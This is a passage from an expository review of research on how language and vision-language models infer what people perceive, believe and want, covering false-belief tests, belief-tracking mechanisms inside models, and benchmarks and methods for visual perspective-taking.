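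| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She also visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She also recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |

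Spelling out what "transparent" means made no difference. The only change that greatly improved GPT-4's answers was saying that Anna recognised the contents, so GPT-4 had failed to infer that she would know what she was looking at. The last two rows show that a longer story, or any mention of Anna's mind, would not have been enough. When the story said that she recognised the contents, GPT-4 usually got her taste right as well. This is rare direct evidence that a language model can infer the wrong preference because it misjudges what someone has perceived.

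Those versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, because newer models may have been trained on the published ones. They tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. These models did better on altered stories and reworded prompts than models that answer straight away. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding the right answer, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

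The advantage doesn't appear on every test. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on three sets of questions. One set, HiToM, includes questions as deeply nested as what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on this set at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were concentrated in answers 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, which Gong and colleagues take as a sign that long deliberation harms accuracy. However, wherever a model allowed it, they capped answers at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 8,000 characters of English. Some of the long answers may therefore have been wrong only because they were cut short.

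### Who saw what, and what they therefore believe

A model that gets the transparent bag question wrong may have misjudged what Sam could see, or it may have drawn the wrong conclusion about what Sam believes. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested separately whether models can infer what a character perceives (perception inference) and what the character believes as a result (perception-to-belief inference).

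Jung and colleagues took two existing sets of questions, ToMi and FANToM, and labelled every sentence with the characters who had perceived it. In ToMi, characters move around rooms and shift objects. In one story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar with some boots in a cupboard. Lucas leaves, Ella moves the boots to the pantry, and the model has to say where Lucas will look for them. FANToM uses conversations. In one, Gianna leaves to change her clothes, and while she is away Sara and Javier talk about training their pets. The model has to work out what Gianna knows about this when she comes back.

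Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3 70B, first had to supply these labels themselves. On average, they labeled 78% of the sentences correctly in ToMi and 93% in FANToM. In FANToM they did about as well when a character ended up with a false belief as when everyone knew the truth, and the same was true of most of the models in ToMi. But the averages could hide a serious weakness, because most sentences are easy to label and the answer to the belief question may depend on a single sentence.

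The researchers avoided that problem by giving the models the correct labels. The eight models' average on ToMi's belief questions then rose from 71% to 83% in stories where a character has a true belief, but only from 50% to 52% in stories with a false belief. Even with a list showing that Lucas did not perceive Ella moving the boots, the models often answered as if he knew. In FANToM, a model had to answer five kinds of question correctly about the same piece of information. No model did so in more than 2% of false-belief cases without the labels, or 5% with them.

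Jung and colleagues suggest that the models failed to ignore what the character didn't know. They tested this by deleting every sentence about something the character hadn't perceived. The model then read only that Lucas entered the cellar, that the boots were in the cupboard there, and that he left for the porch. The table gives scores on false-belief questions in ToMi.

| Model | Story alone | Story with correct labels | Only what the character perceived, by correct labels | Only what the character perceived, by the model's own labels |
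|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 72% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 86% | 99% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 38% | 99% | 94% |
| Llama-3 70B | 80% | 32% | 98% | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60% | 61% | 97% | 96% |

Comparing the two middle columns is the most informative, because the model has the same correct information about who perceived what in both. Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 38% to 99% when the only change was removing what Lucas had missed.

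The last column shows results for a method that Jung and colleagues call PercepToM. The model labels each sentence with the characters who perceive it, a simple program keeps only the sentences labeled with the name of the character in question, and the model answers from those alone. The method's largest gain on FANToM was for GPT-4o, which rose from 2% to 57% in false-belief cases. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had gained a lot on ToMi, reached only 7%. The method depends on accurate labels. Llama-3 scored 98% with correct labels, but with its own labels it did worse than with the plain story.

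SimToM, an earlier method by Alex Wilf and colleagues, leaves the filtering to the language model, which picks out the events the character knows about in one prompt and answers the question using only those in another. In Jung and colleagues' comparison on the same false-belief questions, SimToM raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 78% to 87% and Mixtral's from 60% to 66%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 90% to 45%. Jung and colleagues also point out that SimToM's prompts contain hints written specifically for ToMi.

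Filtering makes the question easier. Once the sentence about the pantry is removed, the story matches Lucas's belief, and the model has only an ordinary reading question to answer. In the screen case, the equivalent would be deleting object B from the description before asking what the woman likes, given what she reached for. This would prevent the forgetful observer's mistake. But this kind of filter assumes that people believe only what they have perceived. It would leave out the hungry student's hope of finding a Mexican food truck round the corner, because he never saw one there, and that hope is needed to explain his detour.

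### When a clue is enough to change someone's mind

In most of these stories, a character either sees an event and learns the truth, or misses it. Real clues are often less conclusive. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge how much a clue should change someone's belief. This judgment is the step from percept to belief in Baker and colleagues' equation.

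In one story, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting foam that is light, airy and almond-like would give her good reason to change her mind, but only noticing a carton of almond milk nearby would not, because the carton may have nothing to do with her drink.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Noor is 90% sure her drink contains oat milk. She then sees a carton of almond milk, which is twice as likely to be there if her drink contains almond milk as if it contains oat milk. Her confidence falls to 82%, so she should still think the milk is oat. If she instead tastes almond, and that taste is fifty times as likely with almond milk as with oat milk, her confidence falls to 15%.

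Chan and colleagues adapted 220 stories from two earlier collections and used several language models to write clues for them. The clues cover the five usual senses and the sense of one's own body's position and movement, but the models read all the clues as text. Three people judged whether each clue was sufficient, plausible but insufficient, or irrelevant. They removed the unsuitable clues, which left 2,415.

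The team asked 18 models whether the character should change their belief and, in a separate multiple-choice question, what the character would believe afterwards. With direct prompting, which asks for the answer but not the reasoning, MiniMax-M2.5 scored highest on detecting a change, at 86%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored highest on naming the resulting belief, at 75%. Three graduate students scored 94% on both. When the story contained a second, distracting clue, the best models scored 81% and 71%, and the students about 90%. The team did not test the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may come closer to the students' scores.

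The most common error was over-updating, or concluding from too weak a clue that a character had changed their mind. Models were good at accepting sufficient clues but much worse at rejecting plausible but insufficient ones. The gap between the two success rates was 69 percentage points for GPT-4o and 46 points even for MiniMax-M2.5. Models made fewer errors on irrelevant clues, so they weren't just answering "yes" to everything.

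A comparison of 138 groups of matched clues supports this. The clues in each group shared the same story, earlier belief, event and sense. Models judged both clues correctly in 47% of cases when a sufficient clue was paired with an irrelevant one, and in only 27% when it was paired with a plausible but insufficient one.

Some of these errors are debatable. When a clue was plausible but insufficient, 49% of the answers to the multiple-choice question gave the character the new belief and another 26% said the character would be unsure. Chan and colleagues count both as wrong, because the character should keep the old belief. But they acknowledge that the character might reasonably become less confident, and someone who sees the carton might well start to wonder. The answers in which the character switched beliefs altogether are much harder to defend.

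Asking models to reason step by step helped only a little. In the test with distracting clues, eight models on average rejected insufficient clues 2.4 percentage points more often and detected sufficient ones 2.1 points less often.

Over-updating could easily lead to wrong conclusions about preferences. Suppose Noor asked for oat milk, glanced at the carton and drank the coffee without complaint. A machine that over-updates would infer that she knew it was almond milk and didn't mind. Like the forgetful observer, it would credit her with knowledge she doesn't have. Some of the stories come even closer to preference inference. They start with one character's belief that another likes something, and the model has to judge whether a clue is enough to overturn that belief.

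### The dispute over what a pass means

Researchers disagree about what it would mean if a model passed all of these tests. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Kosinski's evidence is mainly about the answers, whereas critics usually alter the stories to find out how the model reaches them.

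Hu and colleagues favour the stricter meaning and illustrate it with the mirror test. An animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it looks in a mirror and touches its own forehead. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for animals. Likewise, the Sally-Anne task may be a good test for children but a poor one for a language model that has read thousands of pages about it.

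Such reading does seem to influence the answers. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 predicted that 80 to 85% of people's answers on a false-belief task with four containers would favour the original container. The true figure was 59 to 71%. In about half of its written reasoning, GPT-5 referred to published findings that 80 to 90% of people choose correctly, but those studies typically used two containers.

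A model can also be right for the wrong reason in subtler ways. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Companies can also keep updating a model on the questions it got wrong, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". Its scores improve, but it may only have memorised more answers. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models that no longer change. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson from research on animals, where scientists rule out simpler explanations, such as associative learning, one by one.

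Failures can also mislead, because altered stories are often more complicated and a model may misunderstand the physics or the vocabulary rather than the character's mind. Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models. The wording of a story can also suggest the wrong answer. If a story states that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, readers may assume the detail matters and conclude that she has to rely on the label. A puppet show of the same events would not give that impression.

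*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* shows that a test score can be hard to interpret. The study compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on questions about false beliefs, but poorly at recognising when a character had unknowingly said something tactless. Further tests suggested that it could make the inference but avoided committing to an answer. LLaMA2 outperformed people on the questions about tactless remarks, apparently because it tended to treat characters as ignorant.

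To infer people's preferences, a machine has to be right about what they know, but it doesn't have to think as they do. Its method still matters because it affects which new cases the machine will get right. A model that has learned the pattern of the Sally-Anne story may do well on hundreds of variations and fail when a shopper overlooks a packet of peanuts, a situation unlike the story.

### Tracing beliefs inside a model

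Researchers can also look inside a model for the method it uses to track what characters believe. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using very simple stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person couldn't know. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose internal calculations are open to inspection.

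Llama processes a text in 80 layers. At each layer, it updates a long list of numbers for every token, and a process called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Prakash and colleagues found that the model keeps track of beliefs using what they call a lookback. It stores a piece of information with a label and later uses a matching label to retrieve it.

The tickets are labels for the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. The model attaches the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", along with coffee's own label, "second drink". When the question asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the drink with the matching labels and retrieves its label, "second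 drink". In another lookback, the model uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". This arrangement suits a system that reads the story before the question.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on two stories. In the original story, the correct answer was coffee, the second drink. The other story mentioned the characters in the opposite order and used different drinks, so the correct answer was tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the numbers the model had computed for the last token in the tea run into the coffee run, then checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

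When the researchers copied the numbers after layer 56, the model answered "tea", which means that the numbers already carried the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which neither run would have produced on its own. That answer makes sense only if the copied numbers represented "first drink", because beer was the first drink in the original story. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the numbers attached to the two drinks in layers 33 to 38, and the model again named the wrong drink, as the account predicts. They repeated each experiment on 80 pairs of stories.

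Some stories include a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." When asked what Bob believes is in Carla's cup, the model should then answer "coffee", but it should answer "unknown" if the story says Bob can't see what Carla does. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another label, a visibility ID, for the sentence about what Bob can see, and uses it to look up information about the person being watched.

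In one test, researchers copied a model's internal numbers from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Up to layer 23, replacing the numbers for the sentence about visibility was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, replacing the numbers for the question and answer was enough. Between those layers, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. This would be expected if the sentence and the question each hold one of two pieces of information that the model matches at that stage.

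In this step, the model probably retrieves the order label of the person being watched, but stories with only two characters can't settle the question. The researchers report similar mechanisms in two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and in stories from BigToM, a collection with more varied plots. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain how it succeeds, not why other models fail on the transparent bag. The model is also told outright who can see whom. A model given a picture would have to infer this, and even then might not use it when interpreting an action.

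Other researchers have found that they can use a simple formula to work out different characters' beliefs from a model's internal numbers, and that changing those numbers changes the model's answers. Hu and colleagues welcome such work, but warn that researchers must still define which internal process would count as reasoning about another mind. They suggest looking for beliefs, desires and goals, the variables in models like Baker and colleagues'. Prakash and colleagues' experiments cover only beliefs. In their stories, Bob and Carla fill their containers to complete an order, and no question depends on what either would like to drink.

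## Tests of vision-language models on what another person can see

The stories in these tests usually describe where everyone is and what happens in front of them. A machine watching the woman at the table through a camera has to work out from the image which way she faces and whether the screen is between her and object B. Several teams have tested how well vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can do this.

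### Whether something is in view

The easiest question is whether something is visible at all. Tripathi (2026) tested this in *VB* with the Visibility Benchmark, a collection of 100 sets of photographs and questions. A typical set starts with a photograph and a false claim about it, such as that a laundry basket is visible when it is out of frame. Tripathi then photographed the scene again with one small change that made the claim true, and separately reworded the claim to reverse its meaning. A model that guesses from what such scenes usually contain would give the same answer for both photographs. Models could answer "true" or "false" or decline to answer, and they also gave their confidence.

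The overall score, which has a maximum of 1, depends mostly on whether answers are correct and confident. GPT-4o scored 0.728, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.727, GPT-5 0.625 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.570, and the best open model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 0.505. GPT-5 lost points because it declined to answer 78 of the 300 scored questions. It got 85% of the rest right, the highest rate of the nine models, so the ranking partly reflects how cautious the models were. Most models handled a reworded question better than a changed scene in the photograph. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered the original question correctly, it was right 87% of the time after the rewording and 66% after the scene change.

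Most of these questions are about what the camera can see. Only seven of the 100 sets are about what one person knows about another person's view, such as "Does Bob know Alice cannot see the card?" Of the 21 scored questions in those seven sets, GPT-4o got 20 right, GPT-5 got 18 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14. By design, the correct answer to two thirds of the questions is "true", so always answering "true" would also get 14 right. Even GPT-4o's accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 99%.

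*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rotating-figure task from experiments on people. The task directly tests whether a model can tell what someone else sees. The model views a room from above, where a figure stands near a number or letter on the floor and can face in any direction. The simplest question is whether the figure can see the symbol, which is either in front of the figure or behind it. Luo and Johnson gave six-month-olds a similar problem when their actor sat with her back to the second object.

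Guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 99% of the time when the figure faced within 45 degrees of the viewer's own direction and 98% when it faced nearly the opposite way, but only 81 to 83% at angles in between. GPT-4o scored between 67% and 78% depending on the angle. OpenAI's o3 scored 75 to 79% at every angle and often gave invalid answers. The models had trouble telling from above which way the figure was facing, so the team drew an arrow on the image to show it, which footage from a camera in a shop or kitchen would not have.

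### Where someone is looking

Without an arrow, a model has to judge where a person is looking from their body, head and eyes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. Models had to identify which of two, three or four objects a man at a table was looking at in 1,360 photographs. The table shows the results for photographs in which he turned his head freely. The human figures come from 59 people who saw a similar set of photographs.

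| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

In an earlier round with 111 models, 94 did not do significantly better than chance.

To find out why, the team took some photographs in which the man kept his head still and moved only his eyes. GPT-5.2 named the object his head pointed at more often than the one he was looking at, and its answers hardly depended on his eyes. It scored 39% on a sample of photographs both at the original resolution and at more than twice the width and height. Listing the objects from left to right in the question raised its accuracy by only two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is that training data contain few images in which the head and eyes point in different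 directions. In support of this, training a specialised gaze program, GazeLLE, on some of their photographs raised its accuracy on such images from 16% to 34%.

Ignoring the eyes can't fully explain why the models did worse than people, because they did worse even when the man's head pointed at the right object. The team told the models to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. GPT-5.2 complied, and it might do better if it could first describe the man's face.

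The screen case rarely requires this much precision. Whether the woman can choose B depends on whether B was in her view at some point, not on where her eyes pointed in a single picture. The direction of her head and body would usually show whether she could see B. Her eyes matter more when several things are in view and the question is which of them she noticed. The supermarket shopper who bought the expensive peanuts had both packs in front of her, and a camera that tracked her eyes might have shown that she never looked at the cheaper one.

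### How a thing looks from the other side

Level-2 perspective-taking is harder than level 1 for models, as it is for children. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipSet, a test that uses photographs of a card printed with a few characters and a toy monkey on the far side. The model has to say what the monkey sees. If the card reads "81" to the camera, the options are "18" (the correct answer), "81" (the camera's own view), and two other wrong answers, "78" and "87". There are 28 cards, each shown with the options in 12 different orders.

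The 103 open models averaged 9%, where guessing would score 25%. The best scored 34%. The models gave the view from the camera's position in 76% of all their answers. A model that tried to rotate the characters and did it badly should pick "78" or "87" fairly often, but those two options made up only 14% of answers.

Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models two easier questions about the same pictures. When asked whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's, the models were right 90% of the time. When asked what the characters would look like after a half turn, with no mention of the monkey, they averaged 26%, barely better than guessing. They averaged 10% on the full question.

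Wang and colleagues conclude that models have both component skills but can't combine them. They argue that a model's score on the full question should be about the product of its scores on the two component questions, and 22 of the 24 models fell short of that. This is weak evidence for most models, because a model that can't rotate text still gets 25% on the rotation question by guessing, but scores zero on the full question if it answers from the camera's view instead of the monkey's. Two larger models provide stronger evidence, because they could sometimes rotate the text but often failed to when the question was about the monkey. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised that the monkey's view differs and got 51% of rotations right, but only 34% of the full questions. InternVL2.5-38B scored 100%, 51% and 31% on the same measures.

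FlipSet has a flaw that makes its scores harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright with the monkey behind it. From there, the monkey would see a blank back, or a mirror image if the print showed through. But the answer key gives what the monkey would see if the card lay flat between it and the camera, which turns "pond" into "puod". Wang and colleagues report no human scores, and some people might find the question confusing too. Still, being unsure how the card was placed would give a model no good reason to answer with the camera's view, as most models did.

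### A mirror rule

FlipSet uses only half turns, but the rotating-figure task covers every angle, which makes it possible to see how a model gets its answers. Prunty and colleagues asked whether the figure can see the symbol, what the symbol looks like to the figure (a 6 or a 9, for instance), and whether it is on the figure's left or right. In the hardest version, two symbols lie on the floor and the model has to say which number or letter the figure sees on a given side. The table shows the share of correct answers by the angle between the figure's direction and the viewer's.

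| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What symbol does the figure see? | GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| What symbol does the figure see? | o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| Is it on the figure's left or right? | GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| Is it on the figure's left or right? | o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |
| What does the figure see on that side? | o3 | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

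GPT-4o's answers about left and right show the egocentric error. It did well when the figure's left was also the viewer's left, but when the two were reversed it answered correctly only 19% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did best when the figure faced the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, and worst in between. Prunty and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use a mirror rule, swapping left and right and turning a 6 into a 9 when the figure faces the viewer. The rule gives the right answer at 180 degrees without the model having to imagine the figure's view. But if the figure faces the right edge of the picture, its left is towards the top and its right is towards the bottom, so swapping left and right doesn't help. Adults answer such questions accurately at all angles and take longer as the angle grows, which suggests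 that they mentally rotate the scene or themselves.

Part of the dip may occur simply because models find sideways characters hard to read, whoever is looking at them. The team placed each symbol upright for the figure, so at 90 degrees a 6 appeared on its side in the image. o3's accuracy also dips on the questions about left and right, which don't require reading, but by less. The hardest version fits the mirror rule less well. A model would have to swap the sides and also invert the symbol, and o3 succeeded only 31% of the time even when the figure faced the viewer.

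### The newest scores

The models in the rotating-figure task date from 2024 and 2025, and later models do better on similar questions. For *OmniSpatial*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about ordinary photographs and tested models available up to the spring of 2025. Some questions use the camera's view, some use the view of another person or thing in the scene, and some use an imagined position, such as "If you are entering the classroom, on which side are the students?" In September 2026, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, ran the same questions on newer models. Guessing would score roughly 25%. The human scores come from papernotes' *OmniSpatial*, an online summary of the test.

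| | Camera's view | Another's view | Imagined position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 76% | 39% | 40% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 84% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, medium effort | 81% | 56% | 53% |
| People | 99% | 94% | 90% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6-Terra, accuracy rose by 16 percentage points on questions about another person's view, but by only five on questions about the camera's view. GPT-5.6-Terra still scored 38 points below people on questions about another person's view. It scored 26 points lower on these than on questions about the camera's view, while people scored only four points lower, so the questions aren't just harder for everyone. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better on another person's view with more reasoning effort, scoring 48% compared with 43% at medium effort.

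Results are more encouraging on *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which asks questions such as where one person in a photograph is from another person's perspective. On the whole test, which includes questions from the camera's view, GPT-4o scored 35% in 2025 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 33%, while guessing would score 26%. Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on two parts of it. On where things are from a person's viewpoint, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 77% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 60% at high effort. On which way a person is looking, from that person's own position, they scored only 45% and 52%. Li and colleagues had removed photographs in which the eyes and head pointed in clearly different directions, so the models' neglect of the eyes in the gaze study can't explain these low scores.

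None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of December 2026, and the trend on OmniSpatial suggests that those would score higher.

### Rebuilding the scene

If models are good at the camera's view and bad at other people's, one remedy is to turn the other person's view into a camera's view. *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (Lee, Je and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this, called Abstract Perspective Change (APC). The vision-language model first lists the objects that matter for the question. Separate programs then find each object in the picture and estimate its distance and the direction it faces, which gives a rough three-dimensional map with the camera at its centre. The model identifies whose perspective the question is about, and the system recalculates the map with that person at the centre.

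Seen from above, the calculation is short. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the person's position and $\mathbf{o}$ the object's. Let $\mathbf{f}$ be an arrow of length one in the direction the person faces, and $\mathbf{r}$ an arrow of length one towards the person's right. Then

$$\text{distance ahead}=(\mathbf{o}-\mathbf{p})\cdot\mathbf{f},\qquad \text{distance to the right}=(\mathbf{o}-\mathbf{p})\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

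Suppose a man stands four metres in front of the camera and faces it, and a dog sits two metres in front of the camera and one metre to the camera's right. With the camera at $(0,0)$, the man is at $\mathbf{p}=(0,4)$ and the dog is at $\mathbf{o}=(1,2)$. The man's forward direction is $\mathbf{f}=(0,-1)$ and his rightward direction is $\mathbf{r}=(-1,0)$. The difference $\mathbf{o}-\mathbf{p}$ is $(1,-2)$, so the dog is 2 metres ahead of the man and −1 metre to his right, or one metre to his left, although it is on the right from the camera's viewpoint.

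Finally, the system gives the model either these coordinates or a simple drawing of the new view that shows each object as a coloured cube. It also rewords the question, so "Is the dog on the man's left?" becomes a question about where the red cube is in the drawing.

Lee and colleagues added APC to Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Without APC | With APC and the drawing |
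|---|---|---|
| Left or right, computer-made scenes | 43% | 90% |
| Visible or not, computer-made scenes | 51% | 90% |
| Left or right, real photographs | 35% | 73% |
| Visible or not, real photographs | 45% | 67% |

On visibility in computer-made scenes, the model scored 90% with the drawing and 71% with the coordinates, because it often made logical mistakes with the numbers. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores on real photographs to errors in the estimated positions and directions, which carry over into the later steps.

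APC would not necessarily help with the screen. Its visibility questions concern whether something is in front of a person or behind them. APC represents every object as a cube of the same size, and its map contains only the objects that the model selects as relevant to the question. If someone asks whether the woman can see B, the model might list the woman and B but not the screen. The drawing would then show B in plain view.

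### Drawing the other person's axes

LeRF, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps the original photograph. The model marks a point on the person whose view matters and the ends of three arrows, which point forward, left and up from that person's perspective. A small program draws the arrows, and the model uses the marked photograph to answer. It can skip the arrows when the question is about the camera's view.

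Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5, a newer open model, in two stages. They first trained it to place the arrows, using images in which the true directions were known. They then trained it on about 8,000 questions about perspective, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. For comparison, they also ran Qwen3.5 with APC. The last column shows scores on ViewSpatial-Bench's questions about where things are from a person's viewpoint.

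| | Camera's view | Another's view | Imagined position | Where things are for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 47% | 45% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with APC | 42% | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with LeRF | 74% | 54% | 56% | 74% |

LeRF brought this small model close to GPT-5.6-Terra on questions about other viewpoints, but lowered its score by six points on questions about the camera's view. The arrows themselves can hardly have caused this drop, because the model drew them for only 3% of the camera questions. The training probably made the model slightly worse at ordinary questions.

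Most of the benefit also seems to come from the training. A version that went through both stages but never saw arrows on the picture scored 57.2% across the three OmniSpatial categories, compared with 58.0% for the full method and 52.8% for the untrained model. The arrows made a clear difference only for imagined positions, where they raised the score from 49% to 56%. The pictures for those questions may have nobody in them, so the arrows mark a viewpoint that the model would otherwise have to keep track of. The model does use the arrows, since its score on imagined positions fell by eight points when Xiao and colleagues turned them by 90 degrees without telling the model.

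APC made Qwen3.5 worse at nearly everything, although it had greatly improved Qwen2.5-VL on simpler questions. Its cubes leave out most of what is in the photograph, and it changes the perspective even when the question doesn't require it. Perhaps it helps only models so bad at perspective that the help outweighs the lost detail. However, Xiao and colleagues were comparing APC with their own method, and a version of APC tuned for these questions might do better.

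Training on questions about another viewpoint can greatly improve a model's score, even without arrows or maps. Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, showed models a room with a marked spot and asked, for example, whether a chair would be on the left or right of someone who moved there and turned. GPT-5 scored 80%, and several small open models scored about 50%, near chance. An open model with about seven billion parameters rose from 40% to 97.5% after training on about 20,000 such questions with only the correct answers as feedback. It scored 82% in rooms from a different simulator and 59% on 66 questions from an outside test, so part of what it learned was specific to the rooms used in training. Training it to describe the new view in words before answering gave worse results than training on answers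 alone. *OmniView-Space*, which trains models to map the scene from the viewpoint in question, also reports the highest score among open models on OmniSpatial's other viewpoints.

### Weak vision, weak rotation or neglect

A model that gives the wrong answer about another person's view may have misread the picture, failed to work out the new view, or not considered the other person at all. The evidence suggests that all three happen. The gaze study and the arrow that Prunty and colleagues had to add both suggest that models misread pictures, as does a test in which Xiao and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to mark the three directions for people in photographs. All three arrows were within 30 degrees of the truth for only 4% of the people before training and 70% after, though the untrained model may also have struggled with the unfamiliar format.

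Models' weakness at rotation shows up in FlipSet, where they could barely rotate text even when no monkey was involved, and in the M-shaped scores of o3 and o4-mini. Neglect of another's view is harder to establish, because a model that can't work out that view may answer from its own. The best evidence of neglect is that models improve when simply reminded of the other view. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) reports that, in one version of the Director Task, first asking nine models which blocks the director could see raised their average share of correct moves from 12% to 59%.

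Of these weaknesses, poor rotation matters least for working out what a person can choose from, because the screen case needs only level 1. It does matter in cases like the upside-down menu, or when a person asks for the cup on their right.

Weak vision matters more, but an observer who knows how often a model errs can allow for its mistakes. In the screen case, with the numbers used earlier, the woman has taken A five times, and the careful observer, who gives even odds that the screen hides B from her, is 61% sure that she prefers A. A vision-language model could judge from a photograph whether she can see B. If its judgments are right 80% of the time, roughly o4-mini's accuracy with a figure facing sideways, a report that B is hidden lowers the observer's confidence that she prefers A to 53%, and a report that B is in view raises it to 77%. Several photographs from different angles would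 help further, provided the model's mistakes in them are independent.

Neglect is the most harmful failure because its errors all go in the same direction. A model that answers from the camera's view will report that B is visible in every photograph, whether or not the screen hides it from her. Its reports give the observer no information about what she can see, and more photographs don't help. An observer who trusts them is again 99.998% sure that she prefers A.

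## Tests of perspective-taking and intention reading in the same models

A model that misjudges what a person can see won't necessarily misjudge what the person wants. To look for a link, some researchers test the same models separately on perspective-taking and intention reading and compare the scores. Others use tasks in which working out what a person wants requires considering what the person can see.

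### High scores on intention, low scores on perspective

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 vision-language models on two sets of questions. IntentBench has 100 questions about people's intentions in pictures of ambiguous social situations. PerspectBench has 241 questions based on Jean Piaget's Three Mountains task, in which a child picks the photograph that shows a model landscape as someone else sees it. Its pictures show groups of three or four cans instead of mountains, with a doll facing them from various angles.

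Every model scored above chance on IntentBench (about 25%), but none did on PerspectBench (about 29%). GPT-4o came close to human accuracy on intentions but did worse than most of the other models on perspective. Larger models tended to do better on intentions but not on perspective. Across the 37 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.03.

Gao and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking and intention reading are largely independent in these models. They suggest that a model can read intentions by learning which actions go with which surroundings, whereas level-2 perspective-taking requires an internal model of the scene. If so, a machine might learn what people want without working out what they see.

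The data don't support that last step, because IntentBench doesn't vary what the person in the picture can see. Someone holding a towel next to a wet dog presumably wants to dry it, and an observer can infer this without considering what the person sees. Even if perception mattered in five of the 100 questions, a model that got all five wrong could still score 95%. PerspectBench also tests level 2 perspective-taking, which the screen case doesn't require.

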